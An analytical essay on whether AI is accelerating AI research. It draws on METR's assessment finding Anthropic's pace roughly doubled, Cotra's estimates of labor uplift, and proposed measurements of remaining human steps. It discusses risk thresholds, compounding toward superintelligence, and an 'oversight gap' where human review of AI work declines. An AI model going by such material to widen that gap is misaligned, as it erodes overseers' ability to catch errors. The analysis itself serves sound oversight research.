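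Anthropic argues that the steps people still do may matter less than they seem, because great ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. This is a good reason to expect a lot of progress before agents have good judgment, but a weaker reason to expect research to stop needing people, because somebody still has to decide what to scale up.

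None of the published measures would clearly show the last human step disappearing. OpenAI's percentage could reach 100% while people still chose every task, because it covers only the work they delegate. Anthropic's index would come closer, since a kind of work reaches 5 only when AI does it with little or no help. But needing even a little help can still hold up a project, and the index depends on Claude's ratings of Claude.

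A company could instead count whole projects, from when somebody proposes the idea until the result goes into a model or the team drops it. The useful measures would be the share of projects that needed no human action in between and the share of experiment compute that agents committed without a person's approval. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep detailed records of their agents' sessions, so much of the data probably exists.

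As a cruder indicator, OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. At Cotra's parity milestone, where losing the AI would hurt as much as losing all the people, the answer would be close to 100%. OpenAI could repeat the question every few months to track changes.

An experiment would be more convincing than either. In a random sample of low-risk projects, the company could withhold answers to agents' questions and corrections from researchers, tell the agents to use their own judgment, and compare the finished results with those from other projects. If the agents did as well without this help, that human step would have become optional.

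## Whether measured acceleration shows a break or a smooth rise

If AI speeds up research while people still take part in it, new models should be improving faster than before. AI companies can check this directly because they test every model they train. METR did this at Anthropic in the second half of 2026 and found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, a result that people on all sides have since had to explain.

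### What METR could see

METR's assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

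Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the access went beyond what METR had expected, even though Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR neither asked to use the unreleased models nor used them, but it learned when each model became available to most employees. Those dates matter because a model can help build its successor long before any customer uses it.

METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public. METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the details could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that this makes the work harder to check. The published numbers are therefore only part of METR's case, and readers have to decide how far to trust its judgment about evidence they can't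 examine.

### The estimate and its range

The published evidence centers on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so two models that took different tests can go on one scale, provided other models took both sets. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few of its results overlap with Epoch AI's public data, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

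Anthropic tests for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later scores, then comparing their slopes. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress before then.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
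| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one.

According to Brinsa, the interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Most of the spread in the second row comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. These assumptions matter because the index has no natural unit. If the hardest tasks are assumed to be much harder than the middling ones, a model that starts solving them has improved more, so the same test results look like faster progress. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

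Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the 1.4 in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's own trend is the better guide. Which explanation is right matters a lot, because at 1.4 the company would be well short of doubling.

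Most of the METR team settled on an estimate that progress had sped up by a factor of about two on well-specified tasks, which a computer or a clear rule can grade. The index provides little evidence about whether models' judgment of what to work on is also improving twice as fast.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The current pace is 1.9 times the old one, so AI alone would give a speedup of about 1.7 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues used when they moved their forecasts forward.

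METR's 80% figure is a rough guess. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagree about how much AI contributes. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each would have taken a day or two to code, but now they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for choosing 80%.

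METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the speed-up, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR is much less confident about what did cause it.

The compute that researchers use for experiments is another factor. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more chips for tests. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, with a weight of 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on compute. If both grew in proportion, labor would account for 55% of their joint effect. Since 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

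This is a good objection, although it depends on an incentive rather than a count of Anthropic's chips. One can also reply that AI caused the extra compute indirectly, because Anthropic would not have wanted it otherwise. That reply is enough for someone who only wants to know whether AI is changing the pace of progress. It doesn't help with forecasts of an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, where only the part of the speedup that comes from labor counts.

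### Anthropic's threshold of twice the pace

Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two to define "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets this threshold even if it only expects such a pace, but an increase due to faster growth in compute or other inputs doesn't count.

Anthropic's public August risk report estimated the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speed-up had plausibly passed two overall. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

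METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, the filing for Anthropic's stock offering said that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold, while Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it.

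A threshold like this depends on its baseline, and that baseline has moved before. Epoch AI found that progress on its public index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The pace nearly doubled while AI was doing very little research, so a doubling alone is weak evidence of automation, because a good new training method can produce one too. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so its factor of two comes on top of most of that earlier gain.

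### From twice the pace to ten times the labor

Cotra, who did not work on the assessment and has not seen the redacted parts, argues in three steps that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in what researchers get done.

Cotra begins by separating the two sources of a model's capability, which are the compute used to train it and the methods that make that compute more effective. AI research speeds up only the methods. If better methods used to supply two of every three points of yearly progress, and total progress doubles to six points while chips still add one, methods must add five, or 2.5 times as many as before. If the two sources used to contribute equally, methods must improve three times as fast. Cotra allows a range of two to three because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. This step assumes that training compute kept growing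 at its old rate, which METR is more confident about than any other point. Using only the 1.7-fold speed-up that METR's guess attributes to AI gives 2.1 to 2.4, toward the lower end of her range.

Cotra then asks how much labor it takes to make methods improve two or three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and she assumes that labor and compute matter equally. Labor then has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. This result depends mostly on the assumption of equal weights.

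| Weight on labor | Labor needed if software improves 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 8 | 27 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

She also assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before, and Tadepalli's objection applies here. If researchers ended up with twice as much experiment compute as the old trend would have given them, the range of 4 to 9 falls to 2 to 4.5.

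Cotra's last step raises her estimate of AI's boost to research labor from 4–9 times at the start of the acceleration to perhaps 10 times now, a figure she calls very uncertain. The boost has to grow because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. Leaving chips aside, suppose that research labor had to grow by 50% a year to hold the old pace. At double the pace, it has to multiply by 2.25 each year. Hiring still supplies growth of only 50% a year, so the boost from AI must also grow by 50% a year to keep the new pace going. A boost of 6 times at the start would have to reach about 7.3 times six months later. Cotra assumes that the faster pace has lasted several months with AI as its main cause. If non-AI factors caused much of the speedup in late 2025, as METR suspects, the extra growth is smaller.

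Her factor of ten is serial uplift, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day. Having ten times as many researchers would speed up research much less. With Forethought's exponent for parallel work, matching the serial uplift would take about 46 times the staff.

### Evidence for and against the tenfold figure

In October, Anthropic's staff said on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which Cotra notes is close to her estimate. The match is weak support because the answers came from informal emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In METR's survey of technical workers earlier in the year, respondents reported a much smaller gain in value than in speed.

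Kwa calculated a lower uplift from Anthropic's code output, about 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026. With Cotra's weights, that would make overall progress only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Kwa counted only coding agents, and the models improved over the summer, so both he and Cotra could be right if uplift rose about fourfold within a few months. It seems more likely that extra compute, hiring or a slow comparison period explains part of the gap.

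Ryan Greenblatt's reaction is a useful check because he had said in advance what he expected. In April, in Redwood Research's post on the Mythos Preview model, he thought it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff even four times as productive. His test was demanding, since the company would have to be indifferent between having its AI and having employees who did four hours of work every hour without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

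### What a large uplift with people in the loop would mean

When METR took its measurements, people at Anthropic still chose the problems and approved the important changes, and no category of work there was fully autonomous. If AI even so multiplied their labor by four to ten, then the simplest form of the threshold view is wrong, because it holds that copies and speed add little until the last human step is automated.

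Under strict Amdahl's law, people can get ten times as much done only if the work that still needs them shrinks to a tenth of what it was, even if AI does the rest instantly. In August, Claude led only about a quarter of the work at Anthropic under a person's supervision. It assisted with most of the rest, which also saves time, but that assistance seems unlikely to have cut human hours by nine-tenths. If the elasticity of substitution between kinds of work is 0.5, and people can shift their hours to whatever is scarce, a tenfold uplift is possible while people still do almost a third of the original work. So either extra AI work makes up for some missing human work, which counts against a sharp threshold, or the uplift is well below ten, which removes most of the evidence against one.

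Someone who believes in the threshold could reply that, by Amdahl's formula, most of the gain comes from automating the last tenth of the work, so a company that had reached a tenfold speedup would be at the point where the large gains begin. That is a fair reading of the formula, but it gives up the claim that little happens before the threshold, which is what made the threshold seem more worth watching than the years leading up to it.

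The same inference challenges the strictest view of compute limits. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiment compute is 0.5, unlimited labor can only double the pace of software progress on a given stock of chips. An increase of 2.5 to 3 times would be impossible unless experiment compute had also grown faster. Tadepalli argues that it probably had, and a skeptic who accepts this argument can still hold that the elasticity is low.

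Cotra also concludes that the acceleration could compound. If better AI speeds up researchers, who then build better AI sooner, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. On the threshold view, people should be becoming such a bottleneck at about this point, so the finding would be valuable if outsiders could check it. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

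### One jump or a lasting change

Anthropic's models improved at a steady rate until the spring of 2026. A line through its eight leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose about 13.6 index points a year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a striking leap on many benchmarks. The model scored about 5.8 points above the line, roughly five months ahead of the earlier pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asked whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend.

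The next public model's score seemed to fit the view that the boost was temporary, and that the company had one unusually good result and otherwise went on as before. Claude Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview but scored lower, only about one point above the old trend line, which is within the margin of error. Mowshowitz, who was always skeptical of this view, grants that it is consistent with the results from public models alone.

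Anthropic's recent unreleased models make a one-time jump much harder to defend. When METR included them, Mowshowitz writes, the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and a single step no longer described the data. Brinsa also writes, in his account of the assessment, that the newer models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. But he cautions that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make any later pace look faster by comparison.

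So the evidence favors a lasting increase in the pace, but we can't tell from it whether the pace rose all at once and then stayed level or has been rising all along.

### Why a few scores on one index cannot settle it

Fitting two straight lines produces a break even when the underlying rise is smooth, because the slope can change only where the lines meet. To avoid this in its own search for acceleration, Epoch AI compares a single straight line, lines with a break, and curves that accelerate smoothly, from a very gentle bend to an exponential. Telling these shapes apart takes a lot of data, and they differ little over the range of Anthropic's data.

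Suppose, as a made-up example, that an index used to rise 13.6 points a year and rose 1.9 times as much in the year from October 2025. The pace could have jumped to 1.9 times the old one in October 2025 and stayed there, climbed evenly from 1 to 2.8 times the old pace over the year, or stayed the same apart from a jump from one exceptional model in April 2026.

| Points gained since October 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 | October 2027, if the pattern continues |
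|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change to a faster pace | 12.9 | 25.8 | 51.7 |
| Smooth speed-up | 9.9 | 25.8 | 76.2 |
| One exceptional model | 19.0 | 25.8 | 39.4 |

In April 2026, the sudden change and the smooth speed-up are three points apart. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its public index, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, so the uncertainty about a single model is about twice that gap. The exceptional model is easier to distinguish, at six to nine points above the others, which is why a few extra models were enough to count against it. By October 2027 the three would be far enough apart to distinguish without statistics, but the forecasts that depend on the answer are about the months in between.

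The choice of units also makes acceleration harder to measure, because stretching the top of the scale makes steady progress look like acceleration, and compressing it does the reverse. Such choices partly explain the range of 1.1 to 2.9 in METR's alternative analyses.

But even a perfect index would leave the main question open. The threshold view predicts a break when people drop out of research, which hasn't happened yet, so every score METR analyzed comes from before that point. A sharp bend in the curve in October 2025 would be a sign that AI can speed up research a good deal with people still involved, rather than the predicted break. A perfectly smooth curve would not rule out a break in 2027, because the limit that human steps put on the speed of research can rise smoothly for years and then vanish within months.

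### Measurements that could tell the views apart

More scores won't help much, then. It would be better to measure the human steps themselves and see how output responds as they disappear.

Companies could count how many times people intervene in each finished task. Suppose people intervene eight times in a typical task, and only four times a year later. If waiting for people was the main limit, the company should now finish nearly twice as many tasks, but if chips were the limit, it would finish hardly any more. The count after another year would help distinguish a threshold from a gradual change. A fall from four to two fits a pattern in which the human share of the work keeps halving, while a fall from four to zero fits one in which it shrinks by equal amounts until it disappears. A company would have to count each kind of work separately, since agents at OpenAI already succeed unaided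 far more often at monitoring training runs than at writing serving code, and an average across all kinds would look smooth even if one of them changed suddenly.

The number of useful agents per person would show the same thing. OpenAI's latest figure, 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, amounts to about two agents running around the clock for each person. If agents stopped needing answers from people, this number could rise within a few months to the limit set by available chips. The count would be informative only if it excluded agents that are stuck or repeating one another's work.

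Companies could also test how much output they lose when people step back, as in Cotra's milestones. In the invented company that went from parity to full automation, this loss fell from 88% to 25% in just under a year, although the AI was improving at a constant rate. A sudden fall is therefore consistent with both views and can't distinguish them. A better test is how much the pace of a company that keeps its people rises in the meantime. It would barely rise under the threshold view, because people are holding the company back, but would rise strongly under the gradual view.

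Chan and colleagues propose a longer list of at least 14 measurements. Some cover the extent of automation, such as how researchers divide their time, the number of researchers, how a company splits its compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. Others cover the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, the permissions companies give it, and randomized trials that compare people with AI. The list doesn't give a prediction for each view, but the arguments for the three views imply the predictions below.

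| Measurement | Threshold | Gradual change | Limit moves to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per finished task | Reach zero, and output jumps soon afterwards | Keep halving, and output rises each time | Fall, with less and less effect on output |
| Useful agents per person | A modest number, then as many as the chips allow | Grows steadily | Grows, but the agents wait for experiments |
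| Output lost if people step back | Close to everything, then almost nothing, while the company's pace stays flat | Shrinks while the pace keeps rising | Shrinks, and losing chips becomes the greater loss |
| How researchers spend their time | Reviewing and deciding fill the day | Hours keep moving to the steps that AI can't yet do | Choosing which experiments get chips fills the day |
| Share of research compute that runs AI researchers | Small until people drop out, then much larger | Rises steadily | Levels off, because experiments need the rest |
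| Share of research spending that goes to machines | Held down by the pay of scarce people, then close to 100% | Rises with each task that AI takes over | Rises early, mostly for experiments |
| High-stakes decisions that AI makes | Very few, then most of them within a short time | Spread from cheap decisions to expensive ones | Spread, but the pace hardly changes |

No single row would be decisive. For example, OpenAI's research compute for running coding models has grown 100-fold in six months, which could be the steady rise in the middle column or the early part of a curve that levels off. Chan and colleagues also warn that no one measurement tracks automation perfectly and recommend combining several.

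The most important combination is falling interventions and rising missed errors, which would mean that people are skipping a step that is still needed. Interventions can fall because agents need less help or because people have stopped checking their work. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that people reviewed fell sharply within a year, partly because there were too many to get through. Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". They suggest looking back at finished work for errors that reviewers missed, which would help to separate the two cases.

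Most of this information is inside the companies. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could estimate headcount and the split of compute from public sources, and that companies could record headcount, compute and capital spending fairly easily. Recording researchers' time would take more work. For the sensitive measurements, they recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. This would address Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence, since a government office doesn't compete with AI companies. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full assessment.

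Companies that want to know how much the last human steps in research contributed may have little time to start counting them before they are automated. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's index of how much of its research AI performs. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly be close to automating it fully by the end of that year.
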